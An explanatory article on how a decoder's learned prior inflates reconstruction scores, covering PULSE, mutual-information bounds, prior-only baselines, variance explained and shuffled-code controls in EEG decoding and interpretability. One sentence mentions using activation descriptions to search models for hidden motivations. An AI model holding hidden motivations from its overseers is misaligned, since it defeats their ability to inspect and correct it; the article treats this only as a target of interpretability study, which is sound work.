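# Strong Decoders as a Confound in Reconstruction Tests of Representations

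## What a reconstruction test shows and what a decoder can add

A reconstruction test measures how much a representation keeps of the thing it represents. An experimenter converts an original, such as a photograph or a sentence, into another, usually shorter form, and a second system, the decoder, rebuilds the original from that form alone. If the rebuilt version is close, the experimenter concludes that the representation kept most of what mattered. Engineers run such tests on compression methods, and neuroscientists run them on recordings of brain activity. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, use them to test proposed readings of a model's internal states. But the decoder has usually learned from many examples of the kind of thing it rebuilds, so it can fill gaps in the representation with whatever normally goes there. This knowledge is a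 confound, a second cause of the result, because it can raise the score without the representation being any better.

For example, *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for sharpening portraits that turns a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1024 by 1024, or 4,096 output pixels for every input pixel. The method uses StyleGAN, a neural network that generates portraits, and searches the faces it can produce for one that shrinks back to the small picture. The results look real. In a comparison at a smaller enlargement, 40 raters gave them an average of 3.60 on a five-point scale, against 3.74 for genuine high-resolution photographs. In June 2020 someone put a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama through an online tool built on PULSE. The tool returned a sharp portrait of a white man, according to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial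 Bias Problem*. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported similar changes to the faces of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

Such a result can occur even when the search works correctly. Menon and colleagues showed several visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture, and any of them could have been its source. Shrinking had removed most of the fine detail before the program started, so the program supplied detail that did not come from the small picture.

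### Encoder, code and decoder

The vocabulary comes from the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output by way of a shorter code. *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)*, a chapter of MIT course notes, describes it as an encoder, which turns an original x, a list of d numbers, into a code of k numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a list of d numbers, x̃. Training adjusts both functions to minimize the squared error, the sum of (x_j − x̃_j)² over all d positions. The code has to be shorter than the original (k < d), because otherwise both functions could copy their input and reach zero error without the network learning anything.

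The same terms apply when there is no autoencoder. The encoder is whatever produces the code, and the code is whatever representation is under test, such as a vector, a few tokens, or a paragraph of English. The decoder is whatever rebuilds or predicts the original from the code. In PULSE, the encoder is the shrinking operation, the code is the 256 pixels that remain, and the decoder is StyleGAN together with the search. A reconstruction score is any number that measures how close the output is to the original, such as the squared error between two images or the share of words that match between two texts.

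Sometimes the original is produced by a neural network. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next words from them. When a model processes "bank" in a sentence about a river, the activation at that word might encode the word's sense, the language of the text, and much that no one has identified. Nobody can check a short summary of an activation by looking at the numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for judging a summary indirectly, by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

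What the decoder holds about likely originals before any code arrives is the decoder prior. Suppose the code for a letter consists of the words "complaint to bank". A decoder that has learned from many letters will open with "Dear Sir or Madam" and will often be right, though the greeting appears nowhere in the code. The MIT notes suggest that a short code for a handwritten digit might hold the digit's label, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke. What a 7 looks like then has to come from the decoder. In PULSE the prior belongs to StyleGAN. Menon and colleagues tried other explanations for the program's errors, such as too narrow a search region or too few random starting points, and neither seemed to matter. They put most of the blame on the generator, citing a count by other researchers in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were of white people. (People who recognise Obama in the pixelated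 picture rely on a prior too, one that happens to contain his face.)

A decoder is strong when its prior lets it produce good output from little information in the code. The chapter *Autoencoders* in the textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes an extreme case, an imaginary network whose code is a single number. The encoder numbers the training examples, and the decoder, which has memorised them all, returns the example that matches the number. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that number takes up less than 16 bits. The reconstruction is perfect, but all its detail comes from the decoder's memory, so the scheme would fail on a new image.

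### What a decoder can and cannot add

Information theory sets a firm limit on the decoder. Knowing the code reduces one's uncertainty about the original, and the average size of that reduction is the information the code carries about it, written I(original; code). According to the data processing inequality, nothing a decoder does to the code can increase this quantity:

I(original; code) ≥ I(original; output)

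Venkataramanan (2015) states in *Advanced Communications and Coding*: "Processing the data Y cannot increase the information about X". This is because anyone who has the code can run the decoder on it, so the output gives them no further information about the original. Someone who has only the output has at most as much information about the original as someone who has the code.

*Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) states the condition for the inequality, which is that the last step may depend on the middle one but not on the "history" of the original. General knowledge from training meets this condition because it is the same for every original. A decoder violates the condition if it also receives the image's file name or the text around a missing sentence, because its output can then include information about the particular input that the code never carried. An experimenter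 has to rule this out before relying on the inequality.

A decoder that sees only the code adds no information about the input, but it can still add correct content. Suppose 95 of 100 brain scans show healthy tissue at a certain spot and 5 show a lesion, and the code drops that spot and holds no other hint of the lesion. A decoder that always fills in healthy tissue there will match the original in 95 scans, even though its output there carries no information about who has the lesion. Anyone who takes this 95% accuracy as a measure of the code credits the code with information it lost.

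A reconstruction score is confounded because it rises with both captured information and correctly guessed content. Captured information is what the code carries about the particular input, and guessed content is the part of the output that the decoder supplies from its prior. How much each contributed cannot be determined from the score alone.

The effect can be large enough to change what researchers believe a system does. *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (2019) examined networks that build a three-dimensional model of an object from one photograph, a task that seems to require reasoning about shading, texture and perspective. It found that the networks mainly identified the kind of object and supplied a shape typical of it. Simple baselines that only recognised the object and retrieved a stored shape could beat them. The paper attributed the shortcut to the choice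 of datasets and scoring rules, under which a typical chair was close enough to most chairs to score well.

Neuroscientists had met this problem when they tried to use brain activity to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warned that complex priors make such reconstructions harder to interpret. To get better-looking pictures, a researcher may force the decoder's output to share the statistics of natural images, restrict it to a fixed set of real photographs, or draw it from a generative model. The quality of the result then reflects both the information from the brain region and the prior, so a good picture no longer shows that the region encodes all the detail in it. For example, choosing one photograph from a set of 1,000 takes at most 10 bits of information from the brain, even if the photograph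 has millions of pixels.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas advised researchers to compare each reconstruction with the picture shown, and to consider how far the prior had narrowed the range of possible outputs. They said strong evidence would be a decoder that could precisely reconstruct arbitrary images, natural or unnatural, from the activity of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A prior over natural images would be little help with the unnatural ones. No one had demonstrated such a decoder, and they doubted that producing the most natural-looking reconstruction was the best way to learn what the code contains.

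### Three questions behind one score

People use a reconstruction score to answer at least three questions, and the answers can differ.

Whether the code contains information about the original does not depend on which decoder the experimenter picks. A high reconstruction score does not settle the question, for the reasons above, and neither does a low one, because a decoder finds information only in a format it can use, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas stress. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog produce different patterns of activity in the retina, so the retina contains information that separates them. But across many cats and dogs, the patterns are so entangled that a linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums, would fail to separate the two categories.

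A decoder may ignore an informative code and still score well from its prior, but more often it uses part of the code. The three-dimensional reconstruction networks used the photograph to identify the object's category but ignored most of the cues to its individual shape. Those cues were already in the photograph, so whether a richer code would have helped is a separate question.

A score averages over a whole image or text, but the person reading the output usually wants to know whether the code determines one particular detail. The code determines a detail if every realistic original that fits the code shares it. In a PULSE portrait, the 256 pixels partly determine the position of the head and the colour of the hair, but not the eyelashes, which come out just as sharp.

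An experiment in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) isolates this last question. The researchers blurred MNIST digits, shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, and trained decoders of a single design to reconstruct the originals, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The decoder trained without noise reconstructed the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training. This was possible because no two images in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so each small image still identified its original. The researchers then added noise of size 0.6, which exceeds the distance of 0.2 to 0.4 between the closest small images, so several originals could fit the same small image. The decoder trained at this noise level turned a 4 into a clean 9, though it reconstructed a 7 correctly.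 Both outputs matched their small images to within the noise, so a check for that match would have passed both the false 9 and the correct 7.

A case from January 2026 had worse consequences. After an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" the agent, who wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. A convincing image of a bare face soon circulated. NPR (2026) quoted Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, who warned that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details and that a clear image may be useless for identifying anyone. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that people had attached the name of a Missouri gun shop owner to the face, and that he was not the agent. No decoder could have recovered the covered part of the agent's face from the footage, because the footage didn't show it.

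In a written explanation, the details in question are individual claims, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines what the explanation's overall score indicates about each one.

### Why guessing misleads on unusual inputs

On typical inputs, a guess from the prior is usually right, and its errors often don't matter. Someone looking at a compressed holiday photograph doesn't care whether each blade of grass is in the right place. But the errors are not spread evenly across inputs. In the hypothetical set of brain scans, which were taken to look for lesions, the decoder was right about every healthy patient and wrong about every patient with a lesion.

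Real scanners have produced the same pattern. The 2020 fastMRI challenge invited teams to rebuild brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements, which would shorten the time a patient spends in the machine. The entries scored well on structural similarity, where 1 means identical. At the eightfold reduction, the three finalists averaged between 0.942 and 0.952. Yet Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) reported in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that some models had turned an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a blood vessel or one of the grooves in the brain's surface. The images with invented features also had high similarity scores, so the measure missed the errors that matter most to a patient. It still ranked methods sensibly, since in 16 of 18 cases the finalist with the highest score also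 got the radiologists' best ranking.

Better decoders do not remove the difficulty. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* that an inaccurate prior can put false structures into a medical image. A more accurate prior helps on average, but where the code leaves a detail open, even a perfect prior gives only the probability of each possibility. Cohen (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that the least achievable uncertainty grows as restored images become more realistic, and that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Similar problems appear in recent clinical use. Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial system for faster MRI, in which 94.5% of cases had good or fair image quality, but new artifacts, some of them easy to mistake for disease, appeared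 in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences.

Investigators are usually looking for an unusual case, such as a tumour or one particular face among many. Anthropic, for example, uses its text descriptions of activations to look for hidden motivations, which most models presumably lack. A decoder's prior that reflects ordinary behaviour is least reliable in such cases.

Four uses of reconstruction in machine learning raise the problem in different forms. Designers of compression methods present a short code as sufficient for an image or a text because a generative decoder can rebuild the original from it. In *Your Codec, Your Generator* (2026), for example, the received code stays fixed while a pretrained image generator generates the content around it. Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,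 and judge them partly by how closely the sum matches the activation. Researchers also score written explanations of what a feature inside a model responds to by giving each explanation to another language model, the simulator, and measuring how well the simulator predicts the feature's activations. In natural language autoencoders, the code is a passage of ordinary English that describes an activation, and a second language model has to rebuild the activation from that passage.

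## Working out what the score measures

To separate the code's contribution from the decoder's, an experimenter has to turn the claim that a code is faithful into a quantity. The usual choice is I(original; code), the quantity in the data processing inequality, whose standard name is mutual information. With X for the original, Z for the code, and p(x) and p(x|z) for the probability of an original before and after the code arrives, the formula is:

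I(X;Z) = E[log p(x|z) − log p(x)] = H(X) − H(X|Z)

E is the average over originals and their codes. The entropy H(X) is the average of −log p(x) and measures the uncertainty about the original before the code is known. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Base-2 logarithms give bits, so a code that singles out one of 64 equally likely originals carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

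### A lower bound from any decoder

Nobody can compute p(x|z) for photographs or letters, because that would take the true probability of every possible original given the code. A decoder can supply an approximation, as long as it outputs probabilities and not just one best guess. Let q(x|z) be the probability that the decoder assigns to the true original after receiving the code. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show what follows from putting q in the place of p:

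I(X;Z) = H(X) + E[log q(x|z)] + E[KL(p(x|z), q(x|z))]

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log probability lost by predicting with q when the truth is p. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|z)]

The term E[log q(x|z)] is a reconstruction score. A strong decoder does no harm in this formula, because improving the decoder raises the score only until q equals p, when the bound equals the true information. But the score is misleading when someone reads it without H(X). A score of −50 bits is impressive if the originals have 500 bits of entropy, but if they have 50 bits, a perfect decoder would reach the same score with an empty code.

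H(X) is usually unknown, but Poole and colleagues point out that it cancels in a comparison of two codes for the same originals. The KL term cancels only if both decoders are equally far from the true distribution, and they may not be.

Seybold, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Decoders*, measured a case where ranking two codes by reconstruction loss would have picked the wrong one. They trained variational autoencoders, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, on MNIST digits reduced to pure black and white. One system had a plain decoder that predicted every pixel separately from the code. Another had a much stronger decoder, PixelCNN++, which predicted each pixel from the code and the pixels before it. The rate, an upper limit on the information in the code, was 7.0 nats with the plain decoder and 8.0 nats with the strong one. The average reconstruction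 loss, −log q(x|z), was 123.4 nats for the plain decoder and 52.6 for the strong one. The codes can account for at most 8 of those 71 nats of difference, so the rest came from the strong decoder's better model of how digits look. When Seybold and colleagues ran a digit classifier on the reconstructions, it found the original digit in 81% of the plain decoder's images but in only 47% of the strong decoder's.

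*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the extreme version of this the auto-decoding limit, where the decoder models the originals perfectly and reaches a loss of H(X) while the code carries no information about them. The paper shows this in a toy experiment, with data generated from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. Standard training gave a model that matched the distribution of the data, but its code carried at most 0.0002 nats. Training the same model to use a rate of 0.5 nats gave a code that recovered the hidden variable almost perfectly.

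### Subtracting a baseline

H(X) is the loss of a perfect predictor that receives no code. Since nobody has such a predictor, experimenters substitute a real one, p₀(x), trained without an informative code. This is the prior-only baseline, and subtracting its score gives the gain over prior:

gain = E[log q(x|z)] − E[log p₀(x)]

Both scores fall short of the ideal. The decoder's score is −H(X|Z) minus the decoder's KL term, and the baseline's score is −H(X) minus KL(p, p₀), the cost of predicting with p₀ when the originals really follow p. Subtracting one from the other gives

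gain = I(X;Z) − E[KL(p(x|z), q(x|z))] + KL(p, p₀)

A weak decoder makes the gain too small, and a weak baseline makes it too large. If the decoder is perfect, the gain overstates the captured information by KL(p, p₀).

In the earlier hypothetical brain scans, 95 of 100 patients have healthy tissue at a certain spot, and the code omits that spot. A decoder that has learned these frequencies gives healthy tissue a probability of 95%, and its average loss is 0.29 bits. A baseline that treats healthy tissue and a lesion as equally likely has a loss of 1 bit. The decoder's gain over this baseline is 0.71 bits per patient, although the code holds no information about the spot. If the baseline also assigns healthy tissue a probability of 95%, the gain is zero.

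The baseline therefore has to be as capable as the decoder, with the same architecture, pretraining and training data, and only the code withheld. A large pretrained decoder will show a gain over a small model trained from scratch even if the code is empty. Matching the two makes their shortfalls similar, so they roughly cancel, but they may not cancel exactly.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied this subtraction under the name "difference of entropies" and stressed that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Still, it worked well in their tests. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2. They also estimated how much information one news article carries about a related one. They used a single network both as the language model, without the other article, and as the decoder, with it. The estimate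 was 120 bits for related articles and −2.4 bits for articles paired at random. Information cannot be negative, so the −2.4 gives an idea of the method's error.

Methods that guarantee a lower bound have a different weakness. McAllester and Stratos proved that a method whose lower bound is reliable for every possible distribution will almost always report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats from N examples. With a million examples that is about 47 bits, so such a bound could not have confirmed the 120 bits between related articles. An experimenter with a rich code has to rely on an estimate, which depends on the quality of the baseline.

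### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the code is to read. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a representation that maps every sentence to its own integer. The integer and the vectors of a large language model both identify the sentence, so they have the same mutual information with any property of it, but hardly any decoder could use the integer to predict that property.

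Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the reader. One first fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design. H_V(X) is the lowest average loss that any member of V reaches without a code, and H_V(X|Z) is the lowest that any member reaches with it. The usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

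I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, it is the gain over prior with the best decoder and the best baseline that V allows. Xu and colleagues also require "optional ignorance", which means that any prediction a member of V can make after seeing a code must also be available to V without one. This rules out the mismatch in the brain scan example, where the decoder could answer "95% healthy" and the baseline could not. A larger family can lower both losses, so a stronger decoder does not necessarily yield more usable information.

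Processing the code can increase its usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages determine the sender's plans, but a predictor that cannot break the cipher learns nothing about those plans until someone decrypts the messages. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more exactly that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

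The same subtraction works for one input at a time, as log q(x|z) − log p₀(x). *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this value is negative when the model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. In a reconstruction test, the individual values are worth checking because a good average can hide a group of unusual inputs for which the code made the prediction worse.

Neither reconstruction accuracy nor mutual information depends on what the symbols in a code mean to a person who reads them. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, constructed two variational autoencoders that reconstruct every input perfectly and have equal mutual information. In both systems, each code gets one label from a rule based on the encoder and another from a rule based on the decoder. The two labels always agree in one system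 and never agree in the other. The mismatch is consistent, so no information is lost, but anyone who trusts the labels will misread the codes.

Some decoders receive context besides the code, for instance the paragraph around a missing sentence. The question then is what the code adds to the context C, and the matching quantity is conditional usable information:

I_V(Z→X | C) = H_V(X|C) − H_V(X|C, Z)

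Hewitt and colleagues estimate the code's contribution by training two predictors and taking the difference between their scores. One predictor receives the context and the code, and the other receives the context and a row of zeros in place of the code.

The conditional method scores the code and context together, then subtracts the score for the context alone. Scoring the code and context separately and subtracting measures something else. Suppose the paragraph supplies 40 bits about the missing sentence, and a short code supplies 15 bits that the paragraph lacks. The conditional method gives 55 − 40 = 15, the number of bits the code adds. Subtracting the separate scores gives 15 − 40 = −25, even though the code adds information. Context can also make a code more valuable, as when the context contains the key to an encrypted message.

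Hewitt and colleagues tested the layers of RoBERTa, a language model, for part-of-speech information. The separate subtraction suggested that this information fades in the later layers. The conditional method showed that only the part available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on the sentence persists into deeper layers.

### Fraction of variance explained

Many decoders output a single vector and no probabilities. Researchers then usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

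FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the decoder's output, x̄ is the mean of all originals in the evaluation set, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all positions. An exact reconstruction scores 1, and a decoder that always returns the mean scores 0. A decoder that ignored the code and returned some other original at random would score about −1, because the squared difference between two random originals is, on average, twice the variance.

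FVE is a form of gain over prior. Suppose a predictor must output a round Gaussian of fixed width centered on its guess. Its loss is then the squared error plus a constant, so without a code its best guess is the mean. Xu and colleagues proved that for linear predictors of this kind, the usable information equals the FVE of the best predictor times the total variance. The same algebra applies to any decoder that outputs a single guess.

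This is a very weak prior. The mean of many portraits is a blur that resembles nobody, and a distribution that spreads equally in every direction around it leaves out almost everything a portrait generator has learned about faces. A stronger prior would not change the zero point, because the mean is the best single guess under squared error for any decoder without a code, however much it has learned. The decoder's learned knowledge affects the score only when it receives a code. Even a tiny code that identifies the category lets the decoder output a typical member, and FVE attributes the whole improvement to the code.

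Papers also differ in how they compute the score. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains on the squared error divided by the squared length of each activation, without subtracting the mean, but reports the centred FVE given above. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an "explained variance" without subtracting the mean and warns that it is the fraction of the squared length that the reconstruction recovers. Centred and uncentred scores can differ greatly. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the variance, a decoder that always returns the mean scores 0.90 without centring and 0 with it.

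A few extreme inputs can also dominate either version, because both add up squared errors. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that in some layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. It therefore left out tokens whose squared length was more than 20 times the median. Leaving them out changed the result by less than 0.03 for every other model.

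### An invented example with 64 topics

In this invented example, every original belongs to one of 64 equally likely topics. Differences between the topic means account for 70% of the total variance. The remaining 30% is individual detail, meaning how each original differs from the mean of its topic.

Code A is the 6-bit topic number, and its decoder returns the mean of that topic. The output contains none of the individual detail, so the error is 30% of the variance and the FVE is 0.70. Code B includes the topic and captures half of the detail variance, so its error is 15% and its FVE is 0.85.

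For some originals, code A's FVE of 0.70 would mean that it kept a great deal of information. One example is originals without topics, each made of 100 independent numbers drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. According to a formula that McAllester and Stratos use for their artificial data, d pairs of Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ share −(d/2) log(1 − ρ²) of information. An FVE of 0.70 corresponds to ρ² = 0.70, so the shared information is 50 × log₂(1/0.3), or about 87 bits. Rate-distortion theory, which deals with lossy compression, shows that no shorter code could reach this FVE for such a source.

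Code A reaches the same FVE with 6 bits because its decoder has stored 64 topic means learned from other originals. Real scores are often in this range. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites an FVE of about 0.6 to 0.8 for Anthropic's text descriptions of activations. The score alone cannot show whether the code behind it works like code A.

The KL correction would account for the other 81 bits. Suppose the individual detail is Gaussian with equal variance in each of 100 dimensions, and a decoder turns code A into probabilities by placing a Gaussian cloud of the right width around the topic mean. The baseline is a single round Gaussian cloud around the overall mean, wide enough to cover all topics. The gain over prior is then 50 × log₂(1/0.3), which is again 87 bits, although the code has only 6 bits. The excess of 81 bits is KL(p, p₀), which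 arises because the baseline does not model the originals as 64 tight groups. A baseline that models all 64 groups, without information about which one an original belongs to, reduces the gain to the correct 6 bits.

To correct FVE, one can move its zero point by dividing the error by that of the topic means instead of that of the overall mean. Code A then scores 1 − 30/30 = 0 and code B scores 1 − 15/30 = 0.5. These scores measure how much individual detail each code captures. They also fit the lengths of the codes better. Under the same Gaussian assumption, capturing half of the detail variance takes another 50 × log₂ 2 = 50 bits, so code B is more than nine times as long as code A, but its ordinary FVE is only 0.15 higher.

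Moving the zero point requires knowing the categories, and real data rarely comes with a complete list of them. If the zero point is set using topic means, a code that identifies only the subtopic would still score above zero, even though it contains nothing specific to the individual input. When the categories are unlabelled, shuffling codes between inputs gives some of the same information.

### Picking the original out of a set

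Some experimenters test whether a reconstruction is closer to its own original than to others, instead of reporting a distance. Pairwise identification compares the reconstruction with two candidates, its original and another from the test set, so guessing succeeds half the time.

Code A picks the right candidate 99.2% of the time on this test. The other candidate comes from a different topic 63 times out of 64, and the topic mean is then enough to identify the right one. When both candidates share a topic, code A does no better than chance, so its success rate is 1 − 1/(2 × 64). Code B can score at most 0.8 percentage points higher, although it captures half of the individual detail and code A captures none.

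Shirakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, derived the general formula while examining pictures reconstructed from brain scans. With k equally large categories, and a probability q of choosing correctly between candidates from different categories, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With q = 1, two categories are enough for a score of 75%. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, adds that ten categories give 95%. The formula assumes a large test set. In a small one the problem is worse, because an original is never compared with itself. With exactly one original per topic, no two candidates would share a topic, and code A would score 100%.

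A choice between two candidates can reveal very little information. Poole and colleagues show that an information estimate based on picking the right match out of K candidates cannot exceed log K, which is 1 bit for a pair. McAllester and Stratos ran such an estimator with 128 candidates on data whose true value was 106.3 nats, and it returned 4.85 nats, which is ln 128.

Adding random candidates makes the test harder, but with 100 of them code A would still find the right original about 51% of the time, against 1% by chance. When all the candidates share a topic, code A falls to chance, while code B still succeeds almost every time if the detail covers 100 dimensions. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that in brain decoding, with 100 sufficiently difficult candidates, a genuine reconstruction would succeed about 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%.

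The result also depends on how closeness is measured. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of reconstructions of imagined pictures for which human judges picked the right original 66% of the time. An automatic comparison using CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, was right only 42% of the time. CLIP-based scores can instead be too high when the reconstruction method itself relies on CLIP. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) reanalysed such a method and found pairwise accuracy of about 75% in CLIP's space, although the pictures differed substantially from their targets. An identification score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates, how they were chosen and how similarity was measured.

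## Replacing the code with shuffled, random and same-category codes

An experimenter can observe the decoder's contribution more directly by giving the decoder a null code, meaning one that carries no information about the input, and scoring the output. The test often takes only a second run of the same evaluation, but its result depends on which null code the experimenter picks and whether the decoder can adapt to it.

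### Types of null code

An empty code is a row of zeros, a blank text, or whatever else represents the lack of a code in a given system. It is the easiest replacement to make, but the decoder may not have been trained on one. A decoder trained only on descriptions of about 100 words may produce nonsense from a blank text, and its low score then reflects the unfamiliar input as well as the missing information.

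A random code is noise in the format of a real code. The experimenter matches it to real codes so that it isn't too different from the decoder's usual input. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025), which decodes text from magnetic recordings of brain activity, uses noise with the same scale and variance as the recordings. Even matched noise lacks the correlations between positions that real codes have, so a decoder can still respond to it as an unfamiliar kind of input.

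A shuffled code is a real code that belongs to another input, so it is the kind of code the decoder normally receives. The experimenter reassigns the codes in the test set at random so that no input keeps its own. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) shuffles EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) by assigning them to the wrong sentences. It repeats this with several random seeds and compares the average result with the unshuffled result for each participant. When the code is a written explanation of a feature, the shuffled code is another feature's explanation.

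A same-category shuffle replaces each code with one from another input of the same category. This preserves the category information but removes the individual detail, so it is the null code to use when a decoder might be scoring well from the category alone. If the categories are unlabelled, the experimenter can group similar originals with a clustering algorithm and shuffle within each group. The groups have to be narrow enough, because shuffling within broad topics will lower the reconstruction score even for a code that identifies only subtopics, making it appear to hold individual detail. For a property that varies continuously, such as the length of a letter, *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a statistical counterpart in which one predicts the code from the property, keeps the predicted part, and shuffles only the remainder.

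Whichever replacement is used, the rest of the evaluation should stay the same, including the random seeds of a generative decoder. A single shuffle can score unusually high or low by chance, so the experimenter repeats it many times and counts how often a shuffled run scores at least as well as the real one. If none of 1,000 shuffles does, the p-value is about 0.001. That shows only that the score depends on the code to some extent. Confidence intervals and effect sizes also indicate how large the dependence is, and *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists both among its practices for EEG-to-text work.

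### Swapping the code or retraining the decoder

An experimenter can use null codes in two ways. In a swap, the trained decoder receives null codes only at test time. If its score doesn't change, the decoder was not using whatever the null codes removed. In a retraining experiment, a new decoder of the same design is both trained and tested on null codes. Its score is a prior-only baseline, which measures how well the decoder can reconstruct from the prior alone.

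Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, used random numbers in place of EEG to test systems that turn EEG into sentences. Researchers had recorded the EEG while participants read film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and the systems had to recover the text. Each system combined an EEG encoder with a pretrained language model. Jo and colleagues trained each system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both kinds of input. The score below is BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, for a system built on the language model BART.

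| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1, decoder sees the correct previous words | BLEU-1, decoder sees only its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The second row is the swap and the last row is the retraining experiment. Neither lowered the score, so this decoder made no measurable use of the EEG, and a language model that had never received any EEG did just as well. The gap between the two columns comes from teacher forcing, which earlier work had used to evaluate such systems. With teacher forcing, the decoder receives the correct previous word at every step instead of the one it wrote itself, so most of the sentence reached it without passing through the code. Without teacher forcing, the EEG-trained system responded to a film review with "He was elected to the United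 States House of Representatives in 1946."

The results were slightly better for T5, another language model. Without teacher forcing, it scored 16.64 on real EEG, 15.42 after the swap and 15.54 when trained and tested on noise. The difference of about one point might be a small effect of the EEG, but Jo and colleagues gave no significance test for it. These results show that the decoders made little or no use of the EEG, which may still contain information about what a person reads.

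Later work suggests that this control can distinguish systems whose scores depend on the EEG from those whose scores do not. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) replaced the EEG with noise in both training and testing. On the recordings that Jo and colleagues used, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those with real EEG. On COFETT, a new benchmark without teacher forcing, performance collapsed with noise.

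Swapping the code and retraining without it can also give different results. Suppose a decoder receives a code and the surrounding paragraph, and both reveal that the missing sentence is about a river. A decoder that has learned to rely on the code will do badly when the code is swapped, but one retrained without the code can get the topic from the paragraph and may do just as well as before. The swap shows that the first decoder used the code, but not that the code added information the paragraph lacked.

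Swaps of this sort also force the decoder to extrapolate, a problem described in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). Pairing a paragraph about a river with a code about mortgages creates a combination that never occurred in training, and the decoder's response to it may be arbitrary. The paper's three alternatives all involve training a new model, either without the input in question, with a shuffled version of it, or with a version resampled to fit the other inputs. They gave similar results. Retraining is safer when there is enough compute, but with a very large decoder, a swap may be the only practical option.

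### Null codes in the 64-topic example

In the invented example with 64 topics, differences between topics make up 70% of the variance and individual detail makes up 30%. Code A is only the topic number, and code B also captures half of the detail variance. The table shows each code's FVE in each experiment.

| Experiment | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Real code | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Swap, shuffled across all inputs | −0.70 | −0.85 |
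| Swap, shuffled within the topic | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Retrained on codes shuffled across all inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained on codes shuffled within the topic | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After a full shuffle, the decoder for code A returns the mean of a random topic. The squared distance between the means of two random topics averages twice the variance between topics, or 1.40 in units of the total variance. The individual detail, which the decoder never reproduces, adds 0.30. The error is therefore 1.70, and the FVE is 1 − 1.70 = −0.70.

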